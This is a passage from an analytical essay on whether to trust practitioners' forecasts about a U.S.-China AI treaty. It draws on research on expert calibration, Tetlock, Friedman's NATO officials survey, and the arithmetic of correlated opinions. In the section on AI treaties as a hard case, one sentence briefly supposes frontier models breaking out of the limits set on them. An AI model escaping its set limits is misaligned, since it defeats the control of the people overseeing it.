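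Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a 2026 analysis, goes further and describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking in Geneva". It attributes the channel's collapse after the change of U.S. administration mainly to its reliance on generalist staff. These practitioners agree that staffing mattered but disagree about which side lacked experts. They give anyone designing future talks good reason to ask about staffing, but their accounts of the Geneva talks need checking against the list of delegates.

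Inside knowledge can also show that an apparent success was smaller than it looked. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say that each government already favoured this restraint for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. A modeller might instead assume that each country accepted the limit because the other did. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the statement is weak evidence that the two countries could trade limits on AI.

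### Which agencies could run a dialogue

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a new dialogue on AI, Asia Society examined which agencies could take part. It found what it calls an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where those who know how to test advanced models and those with the power to commit their government are mostly different people.

| Body | What it would bring | What stands in the way |
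|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), U.S. Commerce Department | The U.S. government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models | Its agreements with AI companies are voluntary, and it has no control over releases |
| U.S. National Security Agency | AI expertise and great influence over other agencies | An intelligence agency is an awkward participant in early talks |
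| U.S. Treasury | Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade talks that produced the dialogue | A small staff and little history in AI |
| U.S. Energy Department | Classified testing of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 | It sits outside a U.S. framework centred on cybersecurity |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international AI talks | Lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct other agencies |
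| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links the Chinese institutions most engaged with frontier risks | It is a network, tests no models itself and has no authority to negotiate |

These details matter for treaty design. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national AI safety institutes that could order developers to pause. CAISI, the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute, can't order a company to do anything. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations. China's nearest counterpart is an association of separate institutions. A treaty could require both governments to create bodies with the necessary powers, but its designer would then also have to ask whether they would do so.

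Practitioners can disagree about what to conclude from such knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, and worry that this would make the first meeting political. Asia Society describes Cai as Xi's chief of staff, with direct insight into the agency that approves generative AI services for release. His presence could therefore give the Chinese side some of the authority that its Foreign Ministry lacks.

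They also want different things from the dialogue, so a designer who asked what it could achieve would get different answers from different practitioners. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the talks could set red lines and create a way to manage crises. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both views, consider them too ambitious for the next phase and would limit the talks to sharing technical practices.

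It is too early to judge Asia Society's larger forecast, which was that a process of at least one to two years would lead to technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures instead of a single arms control treaty. Asia Society also expected Bessent to play an important part, and in November he was describing what Trump and Xi had agreed to in Shenzhen. This was easy to predict because Trump had already put him in charge of the trade talks.

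### Forecasts with a record

The best evidence that experienced people can forecast foreign affairs comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then determined what had happened. They agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

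The analysts gave 94 percent of the events a probability on the correct side of 50 percent. Their Brier score was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's research.

Experience helped. Given one randomly chosen event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts, most of whom had more than four years in the unit, would have assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95 percent of the time. Junior analysts would have done so 91 percent of the time.

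The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 and 25 percent to 10, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they converted verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 more forecasts and again found very good calibration and some underconfidence.

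Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the forecasts that gave numerical probabilities because their outcomes were ambiguous, often due to loose wording. Scoring these forecasts as partly right or unknown raised the Brier score only to 0.090, so the exclusions do not explain the result.

The larger difficulty for treaty designers is that the Canadian study scored analysts only on events at most about a year away and left out conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up 15 percent of the judgements in the reports. Designers mostly ask conditional questions, such as whether China would sign if the United States opened its own data centres to inspectors.

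An American comparison gave a less favourable result. Researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports whose contributors were among the most expert analysts on their topics. The reports gave likelihoods in words, so five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. These estimates missed the outcomes by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 30 for an internal prediction market in which intelligence staff traded points on the same questions. The Brier score for the estimates was 0.252, no better than always forecasting 50 percent.

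It isn't clear how much of this was due to the reports. A critic who reanalysed the data found a correlation of 0.52 between what the readers thought a report implied and what they had believed before reading it. Readers whose own forecasts were inaccurate also tended to draw inaccurate forecasts from the reports. Yet the five readers' own forecasts, made before they saw the reports, were not significantly less accurate than those of the market, which had several hundred regular participants.

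The comparison supports trusting experienced analysts, but not necessarily other people's interpretations of them. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' estimates of the probability that the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. The reports were carefully written and the readers were professionals, so someone inferring a probability from a conversation with a former official will probably do worse.

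### Why officials' beliefs matter even when they are wrong

Practitioners' opinions could be useful even if their forecasts were poor, because officials' beliefs help predict what the government will attempt. An official who thinks an agreement is hopeless is unlikely to put it on the agenda or assign staff to it, which may help prevent the agreement. Triolo calls Chinese access to the latest U.S. models "politically radioactive" in Washington, and if most officials agree, few will propose it.

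Officials do not always reason as theories of international cooperation assume. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) ran an experiment with 95 American policy elites, including former members of Congress and senior trade negotiators, who had an average of 22 years' relevant experience. Each read about a trade agreement. Some, chosen at random, learned that an independent mechanism would promptly punish violators, and others that the agreement had no formal punishments. They said how likely they were to sign, then learned that the United States had a 50 percent chance of failing to meet its obligations, and answered again.

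Their willingness to sign fell by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, or about 15 percentage points. Many theories predict a bigger fall when an agreement punishes violators, but the difference was only about 3 percentage points and not statistically significant. This suggests that removing enforcement from an AI treaty, as those theories might lead a designer to do, would do little to win over officials who doubt that Washington would comply. However, the experiment concerned trade, and it measured what people would choose in a hypothetical case, not how well they could predict the results of real agreements.

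Climate diplomacy offers some evidence of how far inside knowledge extends. A team from the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Kassel surveyed 829 negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries about national pledges under the Paris Agreement. In Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate*, the team argues that people who were "in the room" can foresee outcomes much more clearly than other methods of prediction allow. Negotiators were generally much more confident than scientists that their own countries would keep their pledges. The difference shrank, and often disappeared, when the two groups judged other countries.

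This could mean that negotiators know their own governments better, but they could also be defending those governments. The team concedes that elites are often overconfident and may have incentives to overstate their country's credibility, and it promised anonymity to limit such overstatement. The survey recorded expectations and did not check whether countries kept their pledges. Even if negotiators do have special knowledge, it was mostly about their own governments, so American practitioners would have more to offer on the U.S. government than on China's.

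The argument from officials' influence is also strongest for people still in office. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it survived the change of U.S. administration. Former officials may still know the procedures well, but their views on what is worth attempting could fit the last administration better than the current one.

### Opinions that nobody reviews

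A manager reviewed each of the Canadian analysts' forecasts, and the analysts normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting. They also had to defend their assessments to sceptical readers who knew who had written them. Mandel and Barnes regard the forecasts as products of an organisation more than of individuals, and suggest that this accountability made the analysts cautious. They did not test that explanation, although earlier experiments had found that accountability reduces overconfidence. Their results therefore may not apply to the same analysts' casual opinions, which lack these checks.

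Supporters of relying on practitioners have a partial answer to the lack of accuracy scores. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so the absence of a score does not prove that a group lacks skill. Informed readers can also check some practitioner opinions. When a former official writes that CAISI cannot lead the talks, people at CAISI, Commerce and the State Department may read it, and they will know if it is wrong. But a claim that Beijing would never accept inspections can circulate among the same readers for years without reaching anyone who has sat in on the Chinese leadership's discussions.

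## The case for discounting practitioners' forecasts

People who would discount practitioners' views cite studies of how accurate experts' judgements have been. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, recorded political experts' predictions for about twenty years and found that the average expert did little better than guessing. More recently, Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, collected more than 60,000 judgements from national security officials and found that the officials were far too sure of them. Neither researcher asked about AI treaties, which are probably harder to predict than most of what they did ask about.

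### Twenty years of expert predictions

Tetlock ran the first forecasting exercises in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on politics and the economy. They came from universities, government and think tanks, according to the book's opening chapter in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years' experience in their field, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The group therefore included academics and journalists as well as policy professionals.

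The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes some of the questions, such as whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev and whether Canada would fall apart. Experts usually divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping it or gaining it at the next election. Over the years they made about 28,000 predictions, which Tetlock compared with several alternatives.

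| Alternative | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Gave each of the three outcomes the same probability | Slightly worse than the average expert |
| Berkeley undergraduates | Psychology students made their own forecasts | Far worse than the experts, and worse than chance |
| Experts from other fields | Professionals forecast outside their speciality | About as good as the specialists |
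| Extrapolation | Predicted more of the same | Slightly better than the average expert |
| Statistical models | Used equations fitted to past data | Much better than any group of people |

Extrapolation is an awkward benchmark for practitioners because anyone can do it. Neither more years of experience nor access to classified information made Tetlock's experts more accurate. The senior Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes' study did forecast better than their juniors, but they were predicting events at most about a year away. Tetlock says in *How to Win at Forecasting* (2012) that analysts found it very hard to do appreciably better than chance beyond about that point. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to, and treaty designers usually need forecasts for the later years, which Tetlock's experts predicted badly.

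The experts were also overconfident. When they were 80 or 90 percent sure, they were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time. And they expected too much change. LeCompte reports, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, that specialists overrated the chance of change even more than people forecasting outside their field did.

Experts with this bias would predict too many treaties, so a practitioner who says that nobody will sign one next year is at least avoiding that mistake. The bias therefore doesn't give designers a reason to be more hopeful than their advisers. The long term may be different. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that people expect too much change soon but too little later on. A practitioner who is right about next year could still be wrong to confidently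 rule out a treaty by 2040.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and famous people

Better forecasters differed from worse ones mainly in how they thought. Tetlock named the two styles after Isaiah Berlin's "hedgehogs" and "foxes". Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere and often call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes use many ideas, look for evidence against their own view and are more willing to say "maybe". In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner report that hedgehogs did worse than chance, while foxes beat chance and sometimes extrapolation, though not by much.

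Foxes also changed their minds more readily than hedgehogs. When events surprised them, foxes shifted their probabilities by about 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' theorem prescribes for the evidence, and hedgehogs by only 19 percent. Suppose a fox and a hedgehog are both 80 percent sure that Beijing rejects foreign inspectors on principle. Beijing then lets some into one data centre, and by Bayes' theorem their confidence should fall to 50 percent. The fox would end up at about 62 percent and the hedgehog at 74. Hedgehogs responded much more strongly when events confirmed their views, moving 80 percent of the prescribed amount.

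Better-known and more often quoted experts made less reliable guesses, according to a reviewer's summary of Tetlock's book quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*. But the correlations are weaker than this suggests. A passage from the book, quoted in Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, gives a correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight, so each explains about 8 percent of the variation in the other. Tetlock thinks that confident experts both attract journalists and seek them out. A treaty designer who knows only the Washington experts who appear on podcasts may be hearing from a somewhat more confident group than the profession as a whole, but fame is a poor way to tell whether any one of them is wrong.

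Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the likelihood of detailed scenarios, which matters in a field that uses them. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities to a set of more detailed paths, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities for all the paths should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 158 percent across the experts and 209 percent among foxes. Imagining each path made it seem more likely. A practitioner who has just read a year-by-year story like *Plan A* may therefore think an agreement is more likely than if they had simply been asked for its probability.

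### Critics of the famous result

Readers have used Tetlock's book to argue opposite things. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* attacks a journalist for citing the book as a defence of expertise and calls it a "devastating critique" of experts. The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the study, thinks it makes experts look worse than they are. He pointed out on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions experts would consider "dumb", meaning those with obvious answers. The results therefore cover disputed questions and do not show that experts are overconfident about what they have firmly established. Fellow economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that this was a fine hypothesis that somebody should test.

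Caplan's second complaint, on Econlib (2007), was that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps" (Tetlock's name for random guessing). Someone guessing next year's economic growth could in principle say a million percent, but Tetlock ruled out such answers by sorting the possibilities into three sensible ranges. Caplan also thinks the book says too little about the undergraduates, the only laypeople in it, who did far worse than the experts.

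Collins accepts much of this but replies that the fair comparison is with extrapolation, which still beat the average expert. That seems right for treaty designers, who would not otherwise guess at random. Caplan's point about easy questions also helps practitioners less than it might seem to. They would no doubt predict correctly that the Senate will not approve a ban on frontier AI next month, but so would almost anyone who follows the news. Designers need help with questions on which informed people could disagree, which are the kind Tetlock asked.

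A better defence is that the experts may not have tried very hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues write in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the study offered no incentive for people to do their best. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. They answered alone, and probably gave many answers without much thought. This is a good reason to think the same people could do better under other conditions, but much less reason to trust what they say in casual conversation, where the incentives to be accurate are no stronger.

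### Almost 1,900 officials

Tetlock's experts made their predictions decades ago, and many had never served in government. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) reports on a larger and more recent group of 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They took the survey between 2015 and 2023 while studying at an American, Canadian, Norwegian or NATO military college. Seventy-three percent were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians, including people from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. Fifty-nine percent were U.S. citizens. In most classes more than 90 percent of students took part, so the study did not depend on a few volunteers.

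Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Together they made 63,130 estimates. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

When officials gave statements a 90 percent chance of being true, about 58 percent of those statements were true. When they gave 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" to everything. Sixty-eight percent of them scored worse than 0.250, and 16 percent scored worse than they could have expected to by picking probabilities at random.

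Statements that these officials thought likely were true more often than statements they thought unlikely, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of that knowledge. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain. The formula for an expected Brier score gives a rough estimate of how much overconfidence worsened their scores. The shares in this table come from Friedman's numerical answers, for which the figure at 90 percent is 57 rather than 58.

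| Officials' estimate | Share that were true | Expected Brier score | Score if they had stated the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 62% | 0.345 | 0.236 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.354 | 0.245 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.310 | 0.248 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.266 | 0.218 |

On the statements rated 90 percent, overconfidence added 0.109 to the score. Without it, the officials' knowledge would have improved the score by only 0.005, from the 0.250 for always saying 50 percent to 0.245. Someone who knows about the overconfidence can correct for it and avoid most of the added error, but the corrected forecast is still not very informative.

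Friedman advises officials to treat things they think likely as closer to 60 percent than 90, and things they think unlikely as closer to 40 percent than 10. He recommends the same correction for advice from other people. A treaty designer should be careful about raising low estimates this way. If a practitioner gives a proposed treaty a 10 percent chance, and nine in ten such proposals have failed, moving the estimate to 40 percent would probably make it less accurate. The survey supports being less certain than one's adviser, but for rare events that means moving towards the base rate rather than 50 percent.

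### How the question changes the answer

Officials were also biased towards believing whatever statement they were reading. Friedman asked half of one group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the same question with the names swapped. The two statements can't both be true, so the average answers should have added up to at most 100 percent. Across 280 questions of this kind, the total averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 for 244 of them.

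Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. He connects this to U.S. intelligence analysts' mistaken conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for ordinary rockets. The analysts may have made this bias worse by asking only whether Iraq was building a bomb, and it might have helped to ask what else the tubes could be for.

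The same bias could affect an informal consensus on AI. If a researcher asks people in Washington how likely Beijing is to refuse inspections, the answers might average 70 percent. If the question is how likely Beijing is to accept them, the average might be 40 percent, even though the two should add up to 100. A researcher who asked only one of these questions would find a consensus that partly reflected the wording. A simple remedy is to ask different people each version, or to ask everyone to divide 100 percent among several outcomes, such as full inspections, inspections of a few sites, remote monitoring and no verification.

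Friedman also tested forecasts expressed in words, which matters because practitioners seldom give advice in percentages. Some officials chose from a list of terms recommended by the U.S. National Intelligence Council. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, while statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. Officials may therefore deserve more doubt when they say that something almost certainly will happen than when they say that it almost certainly won't. This gives some support to people who expect no AI treaty, provided that they considered whether a treaty would happen rather than agreeing with a statement that Beijing would refuse one.

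### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials how overconfident earlier classes had been. They spent an average of two minutes viewing a graph that compared stated probabilities with the share of statements that were true, and reading that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

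Officials who had seen the two-minute training material scored 0.274, and the others scored 0.291 (lower is better). That is a good improvement for so little training, though nearly all of it came from greater caution, and 0.274 is still worse than the 0.250 an official would score by always answering 50 percent. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that the participating colleges have since made the training part of their core courses. A researcher about to interview former officials could easily give them the same training. Each official took only one survey, however, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a day.

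### What quick answers can tell us

The officials gave quick answers to a survey, and they would presumably think more carefully about a real decision. Friedman therefore describes the results as a measure of intuition. Only 2,546 of the judgements, about 4 percent, were forecasts. Officials were even more overconfident on the forecasts, although these may have been harder than the factual questions.

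Caplan's complaint about Tetlock's questions applies here too. Survey writers look for statements that people can't easily confirm or dismiss, which makes the survey harder than ordinary work. One statement was that Saudi Arabia exports more oil than all other countries combined. Someone who is usually right when they feel 90 percent sure will be right less often when someone else has picked the questions for being tricky. Friedman found much the same overconfidence in virtually every subset of the questions, so a few odd items don't explain it, but the survey as a whole could still have been unusually difficult.

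The study also tested individuals working alone, whereas government assessments often come from groups. Friedman thinks this may explain why his results differ from those of Mandel and Barnes, whose Canadian analysts were too cautious. Group discussion can reduce individual biases when members hold different views, but it can make those biases more extreme when members already agree.

How much these limits weaken the case for discounting depends on what kind of practitioner opinion a designer has. An interagency assessment that several offices have debated for a month is very different from a survey answer. A conference remark is much more like one, since nobody reviewed it and the speaker may have improvised it, unless it concerns something the speaker has thought about for years. But Tetlock's specialists did no better in their own fields than outside them, so long study of a subject is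 not enough by itself to justify confidence about its future.

### AI treaties as a hard case

Tetlock contrasts politics with poker. Poker players get clear feedback after every hand and know which cards are in the deck. People can learn to estimate probabilities well under those conditions, which are close to the ones Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition. Practitioners have had little chance to learn this way about AI treaties. The United States and China have never had a binding treaty on frontier AI, so no practitioner has seen one succeed or collapse.

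Practitioners can learn from feedback when they get enough of it. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in U.S. National Intelligence Estimates, which found that the judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. People forecasting AI treaties have had no such series of cases to learn from. A practitioner who forecasts in 2026 that there will be no treaty by 2035 may retire before anyone can tell whether the forecast was right.

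Even when events provide an answer, people can explain it away. Tetlock recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives foresaw where Gorbachev would take the Soviet Union, yet almost everyone had a convincing explanation afterwards. Experts who had wrongly predicted that a country would fall apart said that it was only a matter of time. People with opposite forecasts about AI diplomacy in 2026 can likewise keep their views after the summit. Someone who used to say that Beijing would never negotiate over AI can dismiss the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November because nobody has published any details, while someone who had predicted a breakthrough can say that it has begun.

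The governments involved are also trying to predict each other. Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound, give the example of an Egyptian in 2011 deciding whether to join a protest. Joining is safer if many others do, so each person has to guess what everyone else will do, and a rumour can change all the guesses at once. Beijing's view of inspections may likewise depend on whether it expects Washington to accept them, and vice versa. If so, the chance of a treaty could stay near zero for years and then rise within weeks, and long experience of the quiet years would be a poor guide to when.

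AI keeps changing, and forecasts of its progress made in the spring of 2026 were out of date by the autumn. What a government would give up depends on what it thinks AI is worth, so judgements about that can go out of date too. An official may have been right in 2024 that China would not give up its freedom to train large models, but that may no longer hold once both governments have seen such models break out of the limits set on them, or once either government believes it is about to win.

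### Whether anyone else does better

Defenders of practitioners can rightly reply that no other group has been shown to forecast events like an AI treaty well. The forecasters of the Good Judgment Project, a tournament team that Tetlock helped lead, earned their reputation on near-term questions. Psychology students did much worse than Tetlock's experts. When Friedman gave one of his surveys to 775 members of the public recruited online, they were roughly as overconfident as the officials.

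Researchers also disagree about whether success in forecasting tournaments is good evidence that someone can forecast a treaty that might follow a catastrophe. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that tournaments are poorly suited to assessing rare, extreme events. Tetlock had earlier considered a related worry, that tournaments give people a false sense of security about a future nobody can foresee. He knew of no evidence for this and thought that people who learn humility about the near future would probably become humbler about the distant future too. Neither side has identified a group with a good record on decade-long questions about international agreements.

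A designer who ignores former officials and trusts a hunch instead will probably gain nothing. But practitioners' forecasts can be inaccurate even if nobody else's are better. If nobody can predict whether China will sign a treaty by 2035, a designer should allow for a wide range of possibilities, even when an experienced practitioner predicts a narrow range.

Extrapolation is also an alternative to practitioners' forecasts. Predicting that there will be no binding U.S.–China treaty on frontier AI next year, because there wasn't one this year, has been right every year so far. This method will fail in the year a treaty arrives, and it doesn't help a treaty designer work out which terms would make one more likely. But practitioners' forecasts of timing add nothing unless they are more accurate than this method, and nobody has checked whether they are.

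In Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock say they believe that additional knowledge stops improving political forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a publication like *The Economist*. If they are right, many treaty designers already forecast about as well as the officials they consult. Designers would still have reasons to consult officials. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, and designers need all of that before they can assign probabilities.

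The discount matters most when a choice depends on a small difference between probabilities. Suppose practitioners give a treaty with inspections a 5 percent chance of being adopted and a voluntary pledge a 60 percent chance. Suppose also that the treaty would do ten times as much good if adopted. Multiplying chance by benefit gives 0.5 for the treaty and 0.6 for the pledge, so the designer should work on the pledge. If the treaty's chance is really 7 percent, it scores 0.7 and becomes the better choice. Nothing in Tetlock's or Friedman's results suggests that experienced people can tell a 5 percent chance from a 7 percent chance on such questions.

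## The case for treating consensus as one weighted input

People who take the middle position accept that practitioners know useful things but often make poor long-range forecasts. They treat an informal consensus as evidence that should move a designer's estimate, and try to work out by how much. That depends on how many independent opinions the consensus contains, and on whether practitioners would have said something different if the truth were different. The arithmetic for both is simple, but some of the inputs have to be guessed.

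### How many experts a group is worth

Suppose 20 policy professionals each estimate how many of China's data centres Beijing would open to foreign inspectors. If their errors are unrelated, some will guess too high and others too low, so averaging the estimates cancels much of the error. But if all 20 rely on the same mistaken briefing, their estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't correct that.

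The correlation between two people's errors, r, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. Let σ² be the variance (the average squared size) of one person's error, and suppose it is the same for everyone. The average of n estimates then has an error with this variance:

Variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The 1 in the brackets comes from each person's own error, and (n − 1)r comes from its overlap with everyone else's. The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts, meaning how many independent experts the group is worth:

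Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, the 20 professionals are worth 20/4.8, or about 4.2 independent experts. If r is 0.5, they are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9, because the whole group then shares half the variance of each person's error, and averaging can reduce only the other half. Averaging two independent experts would also leave half the variance. A group with an r of 0.5 is therefore never worth more than two independent experts, however large it is, and for any positive r the limit is 1/r.

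Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem and called such upper bounds "remarkably low". *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average, as above. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) derives it by adding up the information in correlated experiments, and notes that with an r of 0.1, either 100 or 1,000 trials are worth only about ten independent trials.

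The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of people has the same correlation between their errors, r. Unequal correlations do little harm, because the variance of a plain average depends only on the average correlation. Unequal accuracy matters more, since a designer who knew that one adviser was much better than the rest should give that adviser extra weight. Agreement alone does not show that r is high, because people may agree when they are all correct.

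Under the formula, if r is 0.5, interviewing a 21st colleague from the same circle would raise the group's effective number by 0.004. Interviewing an equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would raise it by 1, provided the designer gave that person about a third of the total weight.

### What r might be

Nobody has measured r for forecasts about AI treaties, but researchers have measured it for other groups. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (2002), Kallen and Cooke examined 28 expert panels, mostly on technical subjects. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a dispersion study for nuclear regulators, and 0.32 among five investment managers estimating office rents in Dutch cities.

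Kallen and Cooke could reject the hypothesis that experts' judgements were independent in only about half of their panels, which they thought was less dependence than many people would have expected. But these panels tended to have more test questions, so dependence in the others may have gone undetected. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, later analysed all the studies in the same Delft database and found that, where experts' judgements were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation forecast better. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Wilson found correlations of 0.67 or higher in 93 percent of studies. This may mean only that at least one pair of experts in each of those studies was that strongly correlated, so 0.67 is best treated as a high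 figure for a whole group.

The table applies the formula to a small group, the 20 professionals, and a group the size of the CFR survey's 362 respondents.

| Average correlation, r | 5 people are worth | 20 people are worth | 362 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 362 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

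Unless r is very low, a survey of hundreds is hardly more accurate than a conversation with 20 people. The survey can still show how opinions differ by age or profession, which a group of 20 is too small to show.

In one model from the voting literature, each person copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) translates models of this kind into correlation coefficients. If the leader and followers are equally accurate, the correlation between two followers, r, is the copying probability squared. So if 20 people in Washington each repeated the view of one respected former official half the time, r would be 0.25 and they would be worth about 3.5 independent experts. For r to reach 0.5, they would have to repeat it about 71 percent of the time.

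*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the loss directly, using nine AI models as judges. The models had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

### Condorcet's theorem and why it fails here

Practitioners give designers verdicts more often than numbers, and a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet seems to support trusting the verdicts of large groups. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance approaches 100 percent as it grows. When each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 21 is right about 83 percent of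 the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. By this reasoning, a broad enough consensus in Washington would almost certainly be correct even if each member were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the number of people who agree is rarely a good guide to whether they are right. People who never discuss a question can still share evidence, concepts and methods, so they tend to be right or wrong together. When the shared evidence is misleading, most of them will be wrong, and adding more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

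The form this correlation takes matters a great deal, as two hypothetical groups show. In both, each person is right 60 percent of the time and the correlation (r) is about 0.5.

- In the copying group, everyone repeats a single source on half of all questions, and the source is right 60 percent of the time. On the other half they judge independently, and a very large majority is almost always right. Overall, it is right 80 percent of the time.
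- In the shared-evidence group, everyone sees the same evidence, which points the right way on 60 percent of questions. Each person is then right 88 percent of the time, but only 18 percent of the time when the evidence misleads. A very large majority is right 60 percent of the time, no more often than any one member.

The formula counts both groups as about two independent experts, so the effective number does not determine how often a majority will be right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* makes this point with a copying group, and *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits the general result to earlier work by Kaniovski. A designer who hears "most people in Washington think so" would need to know which group Washington resembles, which can't be determined from r alone.

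Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) offer a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. This is a reason to ask several practitioners instead of one. But as the group grows, its majority becomes only as reliable as the circumstances its members share, so designers who want to do better need different evidence.

### Would they have said anything else?

Suppose a designer gives an agreement a 30 percent chance of being feasible, then learns that professionals call it infeasible. Suppose also that professionals would say this about 95 percent of infeasible agreements and 70 percent of feasible ones. All three percentages are illustrative.

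Out of 1,000 such agreements, 300 would be feasible and 700 would not. The professionals would reject 665 of the infeasible ones and 210 of the feasible ones, so 24 percent of the 875 they reject would be feasible. Their rejection should therefore lower the designer's estimate of feasibility only from 30 percent to 24 percent.

If professionals rejected only 10 percent of feasible agreements, they would reject 30 feasible ones and the same 665 infeasible ones, and the estimate would fall to about 4 percent.

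Bayes' rule expresses this more compactly:

Odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

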